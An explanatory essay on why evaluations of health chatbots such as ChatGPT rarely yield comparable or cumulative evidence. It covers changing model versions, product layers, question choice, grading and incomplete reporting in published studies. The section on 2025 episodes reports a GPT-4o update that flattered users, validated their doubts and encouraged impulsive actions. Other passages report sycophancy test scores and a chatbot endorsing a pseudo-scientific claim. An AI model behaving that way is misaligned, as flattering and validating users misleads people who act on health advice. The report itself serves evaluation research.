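# Why evaluations of deployed chatbots fail to accumulate into comparable evidence

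## How a chatbot is tested and when two results can be compared

In a chatbot health advice study, researchers put health questions to a chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and evaluate the answers. The number of these studies grew quickly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) already found 137 of them in a search run in October 2023, and researchers have kept publishing more. The result is often the percentage of answers that doctors judged acceptable. Because of how each percentage is produced, together they mostly fail to show how well chatbots handle medical questions or whether they are improving.

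These results matter because many people use chatbots for health information. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by an American health policy organisation, found that 32% of US adults had done so in the past year. A later KFF poll, reported by ABC News in a story KSYL carried as *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026), found that 29% did so at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024. The Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all such users consider the information helpful. But patients often cannot tell whether an answer they find helpful is correct, so someone has to test the chatbot. The CHART Collaborative's *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025), a checklist of what these studies should report, lists regulators,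 hospital managers and patients among their readers.

Outside evaluators test other AI systems in much the same way, by sending a set of prompts and scoring the responses. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* that scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) inform purchases and influence policy. The difficulties that follow are therefore not limited to medicine.

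### A typical study

In *How appropriate are ChatGPT-5's answers to acne questions?* (2026), Caf, Özkoca and colleagues used a common procedure to test ChatGPT-5. A dermatologist compiled the 25 questions that acne patients most often ask in the clinic, such as whether dairy products cause acne and which treatments are safe in pregnancy. Between 8 and 16 August 2025, the researchers entered each question into the ChatGPT website three times, each time in a new session, and saved the 75 answers unedited. Three other dermatologists marked every answer "appropriate" or "inappropriate" without seeing each other's marks. A majority marked 49 of the 75 answers (65.3%) "appropriate".

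Other teams vary the steps. For *Anesthesiologists’ Assessment of the Correctness, Completeness, and Coherence of ChatGPT Answers*, Werry, Barry and colleagues (2026) took common questions from the web pages of anaesthetists' societies and let former patients choose the ten most useful. Twenty-six anaesthetists and trainees then rated ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 5, and the average ratings were between 3.4 and 3.9. The team collected the answers in March and April 2024, and the article appeared in July 2026.

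Both teams tested "ChatGPT", but that name covers several layers. The bottom layer is a large language model, a neural network that uses the text so far to compute which words are likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. One fixed set of weights is a model version, or snapshot, and developers usually identify it by a dated name such as "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05". A name such as "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" is an alias, which the developer can point to a new version at any time. Wang and colleagues had to use both kinds of name in a single audit because the developers did not all offer the same kind.

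A deployed chatbot is the product a company builds around a model. The company adds a system prompt (instructions from the developer or operator that the user normally does not see), search tools, filters and an interface. A researcher can bypass most of these additions by using the API, the programming interface through which software sends questions to a model. The API often lets the researcher set the temperature, which controls how much randomness there is when the software picks each next word from the probabilities the model gives to every possible word. On the website, the company sets the temperature, and Werry and colleagues report that OpenAI did not disclose the value it used.

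An item is one question or case in a test. The reference standard is what the graders judge an answer against, which may be a clinical guideline, an answer key, or their own expert opinion.

### Six inputs to a score

A study's result depends on all of these things together, and it helps to write it as a function:

score = *f*(version, surrounding product, items, prompting procedure, chance, grading)

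Most readers think a score describes a model's *version*. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, moving from GPT 5.3 to GPT 5.4 through the API changed scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points across nine benchmarks.

The *surrounding product* can matter as much. Wang and colleagues submitted identical prompts to the websites and APIs of seven systems within seconds of each other. The API scored 3.4 points higher on average, and 28.4 points higher for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. Sometimes the website scored higher, as when GPT 5.3 Instant got 93.9% there and 91.5% through the API on a test of social bias. For the five systems where they had publicly circulating system prompts, the researchers added these to their API requests, but the average absolute difference only went from 6.5 points to 6.4. They could not confirm that the website and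 API used the same version of each system, so part of the apparent effect of the product may come from the version, and an outsider cannot separate the two.

Similar differences appear in matters closer to health. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times more often on the website than through the API. The difference between the two routes can also change over time. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Grok 4.1 Fast endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim about equally by both routes in November 2025, scoring 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. Three months later, the API score was still 75, but the web score had dropped almost to zero.

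The choice of *items* can change a score more than either. *Evaluation of ChatGPT as a supplementary tool for pituitary adenomas* (2025) tested ChatGPT on 256 questions about one kind of tumour. It correctly answered 47.4% of the questions from professional question banks, 71.7% of those from patients and 78.3% of those from guidelines. The overall score of 55.8% therefore depends on how many questions of each sort were included.

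The *prompting procedure* covers the wording and language of the questions, whether each question starts a new session, and whether the tester asks follow-up questions. Changing it does not always affect the results much. Werry and colleagues asked their ten questions alone and again with an opening sentence saying the user was a patient awaiting an operation, and the typical rating for correctness rose only from 3.4 to 3.5.

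*Chance* affects a chatbot's answers because the software picks words partly at random. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT Dermatology Responses to Common Patient Queries*, Ferreira, Chu and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT about natural treatments for eczema more than once. One answer listed many unsupported methods, and another advised seeing a health professional.

*Grading* turns text into a number, and that number depends on what the graders count as a good answer. In *Assessing the Accuracy and Comprehensiveness of ChatGPT in Offering Clinical Guidance* (2023), 66% of the answers about acne were at least correct, but only 34% were also fully comprehensive. A paper could report either figure as the share of good answers. Graders may also disagree with one another. The three dermatologists in the study by Caf and colleagues agreed in 42.7% of pairwise comparisons, less than the 53.3% expected by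 chance given how often they used each label. The majority vote still yields a single figure, 65.3%, but another panel might well have produced a different one.

A reader can compare two scores if only the input being studied differs, or if the reader knows how much each other mismatch adds to or subtracts from the scores. For example, to test whether a new version is better than an old one, the version should differ and the other five inputs should match. Chance can't be matched between studies, but researchers can estimate the size of its effect by asking each question several times and using enough questions.

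For the other inputs, the requirement to know the effect is hard to meet. Wang and colleagues found that scores averaged 3.4 points lower on the website than through the API, but the differences ranged from more than two points in the website's favour to 28 points in the API's. Subtracting the average from an API score therefore would not reliably predict the website score of a particular chatbot on a particular test.

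### Repeatable, reproducible, comparable, cumulative

Researchers sometimes use different words for the same desirable quality in a result. This section distinguishes four such qualities.

A result is *repeatable* if the same team gets the same answer when it repeats the test in the same way shortly afterwards. This definition follows JCGM's international vocabulary of measurement, whose *repeatability condition of measurement* requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system and location over a short period. Wang and colleagues tested repeatability by running every item five times. Two runs of the same item were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time on the websites.

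Here, a result is *reproducible* if other people can rerun the study. Caf and colleagues went a long way towards this by printing all 25 questions, giving the dates, and putting the answers and ratings online. Another team could enter the same questions, but it could not use the ChatGPT website as it stood in August 2025, so it would be repeating the procedure on a different system.

The meaning of "reproducibility" varies. JCGM uses the word when locations, operators and measuring systems all differ. The computing society ACM calls a result "reproduced" when a different team obtains it with the same set-up, and "replicated" when a different team obtains it with a different set-up. Until 2020 ACM used the two words the other way round, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. Health researchers often mean something else. In *Revolutionizing inflammatory bowel disease healthcare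 communication* (2025), "reproducibility" refers to the consistency of ChatGPT's answers to 30 questions, which is closer to repeatability.

Two results are *comparable* if the scores mean the same thing. JCGM's *metrological comparability of measurement results* gives the example of the distances from the Earth to the Moon and from Paris to London, which can be compared because both trace back to the metre. Chatbot studies have no such common reference. Caf and colleagues compared their 65.3% with the 88% that Ferreira and colleagues had reported. Both studies ran each question in three sessions and had three dermatologists decide by majority vote whether the answers were "appropriate". But Ferreira and colleagues put 31 questions about many skin conditions to GPT-4 in April 2023, while Caf and colleagues asked only about acne, in Turkish, and used GPT-5 and a different panel. Caf and colleagues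 suggest that harder questions, the language and a stricter panel could explain their lower figure. They do not mention the change of version, and they describe the earlier chatbot as based on GPT-5, which did not yet exist in 2023. The two percentages therefore cannot show whether ChatGPT's advice on skin problems got better or worse.

Results are *cumulative* if someone can combine them. If a second clinic put the same 25 acne questions to the same version of the same product and graded the answers by the same rule, its 75 answers could be added to the first 75, and the joint estimate would be more precise than either alone. Combining results takes more than comparability, because a percentage reported without the number of answers may be fit for comparison, but nobody can weight it correctly in an average. Studies usually relate their results to earlier ones more loosely. *Patient Education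 in Bariatric Surgery* (2026) places its own 76% next to 86.8% and 88% from earlier work and describes the findings as in line with one another, although the 88% came from questions about breast cancer. Similar percentages can look like agreement even when each measures something different.

### Studies A and B

Two invented studies show why chatbot results are hard to compare. In Study A, researchers ask "ChatGPT" 40 health questions on the website and report that 85% of the answers were accurate. In Study B, another team asks "ChatGPT" 50 different questions through the API and reports 70%. The abstracts give no other details. If each question received one answer, the first team judged 34 of 40 answers accurate and the second judged 35 of 50 accurate.

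| Input | What the abstracts give | What may have opened the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Version | "ChatGPT" in both | The name covered two different versions |
| Surrounding product | Website in A, API in B | The website added a system prompt or a web search |
| Items | 40 questions in A, 50 others in B | B's questions were harder |
| Prompting procedure | Nothing | One team phrased its questions more helpfully or asked follow-ups |
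| Chance | One figure per study | A had a lucky run: six fewer accepted answers would have put it at 70% too |
| Grading | "Accurate" in both | B's graders also rejected incomplete answers |

The difference in any row could account for the whole 15 points, or several differences could combine, with some raising a score and others lowering it. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, the API usually scored higher than the website, so using the API may have raised Study B's score. If it did, the other inputs must have produced a gap of more than 15 points. Because such effects can offset each other, the two chatbots would not necessarily have been equally good even if both teams had reported 80%.

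## What published health-chatbot studies report and omit

Many of the details missing from Studies A and B are also missing from the full text of real papers. Huo and colleagues screened 7,752 records from three medical databases and found 137 studies, nearly all of them tests of ChatGPT. For each study, they noted what the researchers had written about the chatbot, the questions, how they asked them and how they graded the answers.

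Huo and colleagues ran their search on 27 October 2023, so the review shows how researchers worked in ChatGPT's first year, before any reporting guideline for such studies existed. By 14 June 2023, PubMed listed 599 articles with "ChatGPT" in the title or abstract, compared with four from 2022, according to *ChatGPT and Corporations of Mega-journals Jeopardize the Norms That Underpin Academic Publishing*. The review left out conference abstracts and studies published as letters, which have the least room for methods, so reporting across the first year's work may have been even less complete than in the sample.

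### What the first year's papers left out

The figures below are counts out of 137 studies, because some of the review's percentages are inconsistent. For example, the 135 studies of ChatGPT are 99.3% of the total in the text but 98.5% in a table. A few counts are also slightly off, such as the 20 studies with standardised prompts and 119 without, which add up to 139.

Only one study fully described the model version. Among the ChatGPT studies, 59 gave a model number, "3.5" or "4", and the rest gave none. For much of 2023, OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 for free and GPT-4 to subscribers, so a study that reports only "ChatGPT" could have tested either. When one such study reports a low score and another a high score, readers cannot tell whether the chatbot improved or the studies used different models.

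Giving the date of the queries helps a reader look up which versions the developer was offering at the time. Researchers gave this date in 54 studies. The publication date is a poor substitute because an article can come out long after the tests. *Performance Evaluation and Implications of Large Language Models in Radiology Board Exams*, published in January 2025, reports that its tests took place in late November and early December 2023 and lists the delay as a limitation.

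Two studies reported the temperature setting. Researchers who used the website could not have known it, but without it a later team cannot match the setting through the API. Researchers reported the number of queries in 48 studies and repeated prompts or analyses to check for consistency in three. For most of the others, readers cannot tell whether repeating a prompt would produce a similar answer.

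Researchers shared all their prompts in 93 studies and all the chatbot's answers in 65. Without the prompts, nobody can put the same questions to a newer chatbot or judge how hard they were. The answers become more valuable once a developer withdraws that version of the chatbot, because a new panel can still grade them by a new rule even though no one can question the chatbot again. Nobody can regrade the 72 studies that lack a full set of answers in this way.

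In 89 studies, the investigators judged the chatbot's answers by their own opinion and cited no source. Investigators used clinical guidelines in 21 studies and did not say what they used in 14. A later team can apply the same guideline to new answers, but it can't reproduce the first team's opinions. If opinion-based scores are lower in the later study, readers can't tell whether the chatbot was worse or the panel was stricter.

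Researchers in 16 studies described blinding, meaning that graders did not know where an answer came from. Blinding has little use when a study tests one chatbot without a comparison. When a study compares chatbots with each other or with doctors, graders who know the source may favour the one they expect to be better, and readers cannot correct for that.

Huo and colleagues concluded that none of the 137 studies described the model in enough detail for someone to reproduce the experiment. The findings can still be accurate records of what people saw, such as a dermatologist seeing ChatGPT give dangerous advice in 2023. But without those details, most of the resulting percentages can't be meaningfully compared with a second measurement.

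### Two studies from 2026

Two papers from September 2026 show how much a careful team now records. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* (Gu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested five chatbots on 60 questions about painful diabetic neuropathy, a form of nerve damage that usually starts in the feet. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five on 44 questions that parents might ask about vitamin D deficiency. Both tested ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, and the Chinese chatbots DeepSeek and Doubao. The fifth chatbot was Microsoft Copilot in the first study and Alibaba's Qianwen in the second.

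| Input | Gu and colleagues: nerve pain | Shi and colleagues: vitamin D |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Product names in the article, identifiers shown on the websites in a supplement; 10–14 July 2026 | Names such as ChatGPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 in the article; 10–15 May 2026 |
| Surrounding product | Official websites, with memory, personalisation and browsing off where possible | Standard interfaces at default settings; subscription tier and memory status not recorded |
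| Items | 60 questions chosen from 118, with reasons for each choice | 44 questions chosen from 92, with reasons for each choice |
| Prompting procedure | The question alone, in English, in a new conversation | The question after a fixed instruction, in English, in a new conversation |
| Chance | One answer per question | One answer per question |
| Grading | Five pain specialists, chatbot names hidden, six expected elements per question | Five health professionals, chatbot names hidden, reference answers drawn from guidelines |

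Both papers report far more than most papers from 2023. Both teams gave the dates and the place, supplied their questions, and shuffled the answers before grading, which Huo and colleagues had not found in any study. Gu and colleagues also fixed their grading scheme the day before scoring began and attached the full text of the answers, so another panel could regrade all 300.

Both teams drew on the CHART checklist and are probably more careful than most. In *Performance of large language models in mitral valve surgery patient education*, also from 2026, two surgeons rated answers to only seven questions.

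Even careful papers leave doubts about which models they tested. Shi and colleagues list the details they did not record, including the exact time of each query and how each service routed questions among its models. They could not tell whether the DeepSeek website was running the Pro variant of V4, the Flash variant or a mixture. Doubao's developer updated it on 15 May, the last day of testing, so its 44 answers may come from two versions, and without query times nobody can tell which version gave which answer.

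Gu and colleagues queried each of the five chatbots on a different day, so a temporary fault in one could look like a lasting weakness. If they had spread each chatbot's 60 questions over all five days, a one-day fault would have affected only about a fifth of its answers.

Neither team repeated its questions, so neither could measure how much the answers vary by chance. In the acne study described earlier, by contrast, the researchers asked every question three times.

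Using the API removes some of these doubts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, put 30 Chinese-language questions about loss of vision from brain disease to five models on 15 August 2026. They reported the exact API name of each model, such as "gpt-5.6-sol", turned web search off and added no system prompt. However, they could not verify which snapshot any of the five names referred to. They also left the temperature at its default and collected one answer per question. Their results may not apply to the websites and apps that patients use.

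### Trying to combine the two

The nerve-pain and vitamin D studies reported similar rates of unsafe answers. Gu and colleagues classed 28 of 300 answers (9.3%) as unsafe or potentially unsafe, and Shi and colleagues classed 20 of 220 (9.1%) as unsafe. Because of the remaining gaps in reporting, these results don't establish that chatbots give unsafe health advice about one time in eleven.

The two teams measured different things, however. Gu and colleagues called an answer unsafe only if they could name a specific, plausible way it could cause harm, as with advice to soak a numb foot in warm water. Shi and colleagues used a looser definition that included any departure from safe counselling. They also told every chatbot to "clearly state when medical evaluation or urgent care is needed", and marked answers unsafe if they left out urgent-care advice for emergency symptoms. The looser definition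 should raise the unsafe rate and the instruction should lower it, so the two percentages may match only because effects like these cancelled out.

The choice of questions can also affect a study's results. Gu and colleagues dropped some requests for individual doses and some emergency scenarios because they could not standardise them, and they warn that this may have affected the rate of unsafe responses they reported.

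Reading difficulty is easier to compare, because no human judgement enters the score. Both teams used the same website to apply the same six formulas, which estimate difficulty from features such as word and sentence length. In May, Doubao's answers were the hardest to read on four of the six. On one formula, they scored at about the 14th year of American schooling, compared with the 10th for ChatGPT and DeepSeek. In July, DeepSeek's answers were the hardest on five of the six, and Doubao's were among the easiest.

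A gap of four school years, averaged over 44 questions, is too wide to come from chance differences in the wording of single answers. The order could have reversed because of an update to either chatbot, the change of topic, or the instruction to use plain language, which Shi and colleagues gave and Gu and colleagues did not. Because all three inputs changed at once, a reader cannot tell which mattered.

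The two studies' safety results could have strengthened each other. ChatGPT had the lowest rate of unsafe answers in both (3 of 60 and 2 of 44), and Doubao had the highest (9 of 60 and 6 of 44). The researchers could not rule out chance as the explanation for the differences among the five chatbots in either study. Adding the counts gives 5 of 104 for ChatGPT and 15 of 104 for Doubao, which looks like firmer evidence of a real difference.

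But that addition assumes that each name referred to the same model in May and July. Shi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5.5. According to the version table in Li and colleagues' paper, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol generally available on 9 July. Gu and colleagues began collecting answers the next day. The identifiers in their supplement may show which version the website displayed, but not whether the two versions are equally safe. The total of 104 may therefore combine results from different versions and not describe any one of them.

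### Why each team starts afresh

There are many separate studies partly because they are easy to run. A team needs a browser, a list of questions and a few colleagues to grade the answers. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, a 2025 review, covers 30 studies, and in 24 of them the researchers used the developer's website. Wang, RW and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, sorted 286 studies by the part people played in them. No people took part in 52 of the studies, and in another 85 people only rated answers or supplied comparison material. Nearly half the studies therefore had no participants to recruit or follow up.

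Studies with patients are much rarer than studies without them. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025, about three a day. Of these, 1,048 used real patient data, 19 were prospective randomised trials, and at least a quarter had sample sizes below 30. Tests without patients cost little, so a team could ask each question ten times or repeat the whole test every month, but researchers have mostly used the low cost to produce more separate papers.

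Limited technical expertise is another part of the explanation. Huo and colleagues note that study authors are largely clinicians, who may have no machine-learning specialists to consult. The vitamin D paper's six authors all work in the clinical nutrition department of a children's hospital, and the nerve-pain paper lists its authors' departments as pain medicine, paediatrics, interventional radiology and gynaecology. *Implementation of Chatbot Technology in Health Care*, a 2024 research protocol from a team that had been building a chatbot since 2019, names health scientists' unfamiliarity with the underlying technology as a major obstacle.

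This probably explains why so few early papers mention temperature or distinguish a model from the product around it. It does not explain the missing guidelines and blinding, which are familiar tools in clinical research. Haste and the lack of a checklist seem likelier causes of those omissions. Even a machine-learning colleague could not have supplied every missing detail, because the website does not display the model version.

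Medicine's division into specialties also makes shared questions less likely. Of the 137 early studies, 55 concerned surgery, 51 internal medicine and related fields, 13 primary care, 9 radiology and 7 psychiatry. Each team has a good reason to write its own questions. A pain clinic, for example, wants to know what chatbots tell people with numb feet, which a general set of medical questions would barely cover. Gu and colleagues justify their study by the limited evidence on this condition, and a study of almost any condition could be justified the same way.

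Researchers write new question sets even for topics that other studies have covered. Shi and colleagues discuss two other studies from 2026, one with 22 questions on rickets, the bone disease that vitamin D deficiency causes, and one that included 15 questions on vitamin D. Those papers may have appeared too late for Shi and colleagues to reuse the questions. Still, Shi and colleagues present their own larger set as a contribution, and they acknowledge that differences in versions, questions, graders and definitions of safety limit direct comparison of the numbers. Including the 22 rickets questions unchanged would have given the two studies some questions in common, but it would have made the new paper look less original.

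Researchers rarely set out to continue earlier work. Huo and colleagues found that researchers chose their chatbot to follow up an earlier study in eight of the 137 studies, and gave no reason for their choice in 121. The team that tested models on radiology board questions planned to maintain a database of how new models perform on the same benchmark, but only if it could find the technical resources.

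## Chatbots that change under the same name

A company can change almost every part of a chatbot without changing its name. Suppose a team reused an earlier study's questions and grading rule on a chatbot with the same name and got a lower score. The team would have to work out what each study had tested before concluding that the chatbot had become worse.

### Layers that can change

The most basic change is to the model's weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after adding it to ChatGPT. Each update involved new post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, but users saw the name GPT-4o throughout.

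The practice has continued. OpenAI updated a ChatGPT model six times between October 2025 and August 2026 without renaming it, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, a dated public log. Some of these updates bear directly on health questions. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of distress and direct people to crisis services. The log gives the date and purpose of each update, but usually not how much it changed the answers.

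The same name can even refer to two versions on the same day. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary conversations but left it unchanged in Work and Codex, the parts of ChatGPT for longer tasks and programming. Li and colleagues tested "gpt-5.6-sol" through the API nine days later, so they may have tested a different version from the one ChatGPT subscribers were using. In November, OpenAI released a version of GPT-6.2 Sol made for the Chat tab, as MacRumors reported.

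A chatbot's system prompt can change while its weights stay fixed. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational. The log includes the aim of the change but not the new prompt, so an outsider cannot check whether the change also affected, for example, how readily the chatbot recommends seeing a doctor.

Companies also adjust how long a reasoning model works on a problem before it answers. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking and mistakenly shortened a third, "Extended". It restored that setting on 4 February and only then recorded the change in the log. Anyone who tested "GPT-5.2 Thinking, Extended" in those 25 days got less thinking time than the label implied and had no way to know.

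Another layer selects the model that answers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router, software that sends each question either to a fast model or to a slower reasoning model. According to the GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's design and testing, the router's choice depends on the type and complexity of the conversation, among other things. OpenAI continuously retrained the router on signals such as when users switched models, so the same question could reach different models in different weeks without any announced update. OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users in December 2025 and for Plus and Pro subscribers in September 2026, although ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons.

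Users who reach a usage limit may also get a smaller model. OpenAI replaced one of these fallback models in April 2026 and again in July, and neither replacement appeared in the menu where users choose a model. Researchers who enter dozens of questions in one sitting are more likely than most patients to reach a limit. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT tells users which model is active when they ask, so researchers can sometimes check whether they have been switched.

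Since April 2026, ChatGPT has also been able to answer some common factual questions faster, without using the user's memory or past chats, when it has a "high-confidence answer ready." Users can turn this feature off. OpenAI planned to extend it to more kinds of questions, but it is unclear from the log whether it covers common health questions, which many studies use.

Web search is another source of change. OpenAI revised how ChatGPT searches in September 2025, and in May 2026 it changed when the chatbot decides to search. The pages a search finds would change even if the company changed nothing. A tester can usually see from the links in an answer that a search took place, but not why it found those pages.

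Testers have most control over memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT use details from a person's earlier conversations. They can switch it off or use a temporary chat, which ignores memory by default. If they leave it on, ChatGPT lists some of the memories it used for an answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. Answers can also vary by account, because since January 2026 OpenAI has applied extra safeguards to users it predicts are under 18, based on their behaviour and account information. Users can check in their settings whether these safeguards apply to them, but they cannot see every change to the safeguards.

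The lowest layer is the serving software, which runs the model on the company's computers. Users cannot see it, and a fault there can make answers worse even when the weights, system prompt and name are unchanged.

### Two episodes from 2025

GPT-4o's model version and system prompt both changed within a week in April 2025. OpenAI began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

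A team that tested "GPT-4o" from Thursday to Tuesday could therefore have collected answers from the old version, the new version, and the new version with an altered system prompt, all under one name. Even exact query times would not fully separate the three, because each change reached different users at different times.

OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's release process included no test for sycophancy. Such trials also complicate outside evaluations, because they give a few users the new version before its release. A researcher whose account was included would be testing a version that most patients did not have.

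The second episode involved Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The company's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) disclosed that a bug had degraded some answers from Claude Sonnet 4 between 5 August and 4 September 2025. Another bug affected Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. The bugs affected both the website and the API.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults that Anthropic later identified: a routing error, a wrong setting that corrupted text on some servers, and a fault in how a compiler translated code for one type of chip. Anthropic ran Claude on three types of hardware, and symptoms differed between them, so user reports did not point to a single cause.

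The routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on 31 August. A team that put 50 questions to Sonnet 4 in that hour would have had eight affected requests on average. If four of those requests had produced extra errors, the score would have fallen by eight percentage points. The same test of the same weights could have given a noticeably better result a week earlier or later.

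Anthropic published its first report of these bugs on 9 September, after it had fixed them. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, notes that the company had previously reported another fault, which affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Because a report may appear only after a fix, a researcher who finds an odd result should recheck the developer's incident reports some weeks after the test.

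### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

Researchers were already arguing about how to interpret such changes two years before these episodes. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by putting the same questions to both versions of each model through the API, where OpenAI offered them as dated snapshots. The tasks ranged from mathematics and programming to questions from the US medical licensing exam.

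Most of the attention went to GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime, which fell from 98% in March to 2% in June, as Confino (2023) reported in *Fortune*. Many people took this drop as proof that GPT-4 had become much less capable.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, on the blog AI as Normal Technology (formerly AI Snake Oil), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed the claim that GPT-4 had got worse. They distinguished capability, what a model is able to do, from behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "composite" (not prime) would score zero, although neither could tell the two kinds of number apart. According to the blog, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June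 version almost always guessed "composite". TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023) reports that the decline disappeared when Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers.

Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's score still fell, this time from 84.0% to 51.1%. In June it called nearly every number composite, which gives about 50% on a balanced test. The researchers had told the model to work step by step. The March version did so, in answers averaging 638 characters, while the June version usually gave a one-word answer. The instruction raised the March score from 59.6% to 84.0% but made almost no difference in June.

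A model that always guessed "prime" would also have scored only 50% on the balanced test, so the March version was doing more than that, but it may not have been doing much more. The composite numbers were a random sample from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of composites in that range end in a digit that shows they are divisible by 2 or 5. A model that ruled out those numbers and called all the others prime would also have scored about 84%. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers and found the reasoning mostly sound, but eight answers are too few to establish whether the model usually did much more than check the last digit.

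The evidence therefore shows that GPT-4's behaviour changed, but not that it lost an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said in a later talk that slightly different prompts were needed to bring the capability out. GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2% on the same balanced test, so whether "ChatGPT" had become worse depended on which model someone was using.

Health studies can have the same flaw. Suppose a test consists only of 40 descriptions of emergencies. A chatbot that tells everyone to go to hospital scores 100%. If an update makes it more willing to reassure people, its score may drop, even if it has become better at distinguishing emergencies from minor complaints. Researchers can detect the improvement only if the test also includes minor complaints.

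For patients, though, the difference between ability and behaviour may matter little. Someone with chest pain asks in their own words and acts on the answer, without trying other phrasings to see whether the chatbot could give better advice. A lower score on realistic questions is concerning even if the model's ability is intact, but researchers should describe it as a change in the answers to those questions.

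In 2023, outsiders had little information to explain such changes. The programmer quoted above complained in Willison (2023) that the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here". OpenAI acknowledged that performance on some tasks might get worse, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The company's log is now much more detailed, and after the sycophancy episode OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates. But changes can still go unannounced for weeks, as happened with the thinking-time error of January 2026.

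### Models that disappear before the paper appears

Companies eventually remove a version altogether. OpenAI generally keeps a model in ChatGPT for 90 days after releasing a successor. GPT-5.1 was available there for about four months (November 2025 to March 2026) and GPT-5.2 for about six (December 2025 to June 2026). Academic journals often take longer than that to publish a study.

Caf and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 their acne questions in August 2025, and OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026. Werry and colleagues published their anaesthesia study more than two years after their tests. In that time, OpenAI introduced GPT-4o and then removed it.

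Even a study published within months can describe a chatbot that has since changed. The vitamin D study appeared on 9 September 2026, less than four months after Shi and colleagues finished their queries. In that time, OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5 Instant twice and begun moving free users to GPT-5.6 Luna. Gu and colleagues published their nerve-pain study seven weeks after their last query, but the August changes still came before publication. Gu and colleagues described their subject as the products available during the query period, not stable underlying models.

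A chatbot can change enough between testing and publication to matter for medical advice. When OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default in May 2026, it reported 52.5% fewer hallucinated (made-up) claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on questions about medicine, law and finance, according to Neowin. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time, according to heise online's *OpenAI improves the ChatGPT that almost everyone uses*. A study of the old default published that summer would have described a chatbot that most of them no longer used. The 52.5% figure can't be used to correct that study's score, because OpenAI measured it on its own questions and counted individual claims rather than acceptable answers.

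Saved conversations do not preserve access to the model that produced them. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.2, conversations that had used it continued automatically with GPT-5.5. If researchers reopened one to ask a follow-up question, GPT-5.5 would answer based on the transcript from GPT-5.2.

### Website, alias or dated snapshot

Researchers can avoid some of these changes by choosing how they reach the model. The main options are the website, an API alias and a dated snapshot.

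| | Website | API alias | Dated snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Company can replace them | Company can replace them | Fixed |
| System prompt | Company's own, usually hidden | Tester can write one | Tester can write one |
| Search and memory | Often on by default | Tester decides | Tester decides |
| Serving software | Company can change it | Company can change it | Company can change it |
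| Availability | Often ends months after a successor appears | Name may outlive the version | Ends when the developer withdraws it |
| Typical user | Patients and the public | Software developers | Software developers |

An alias can look more precise than it is. The alias "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" includes a version number, but OpenAI changed the model behind it on 10 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). Three months later, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 Instant under the alias "chat-latest", which has no version number. A paper that identifies a chatbot only by an alias needs to give the query date as much as one that says only "ChatGPT".

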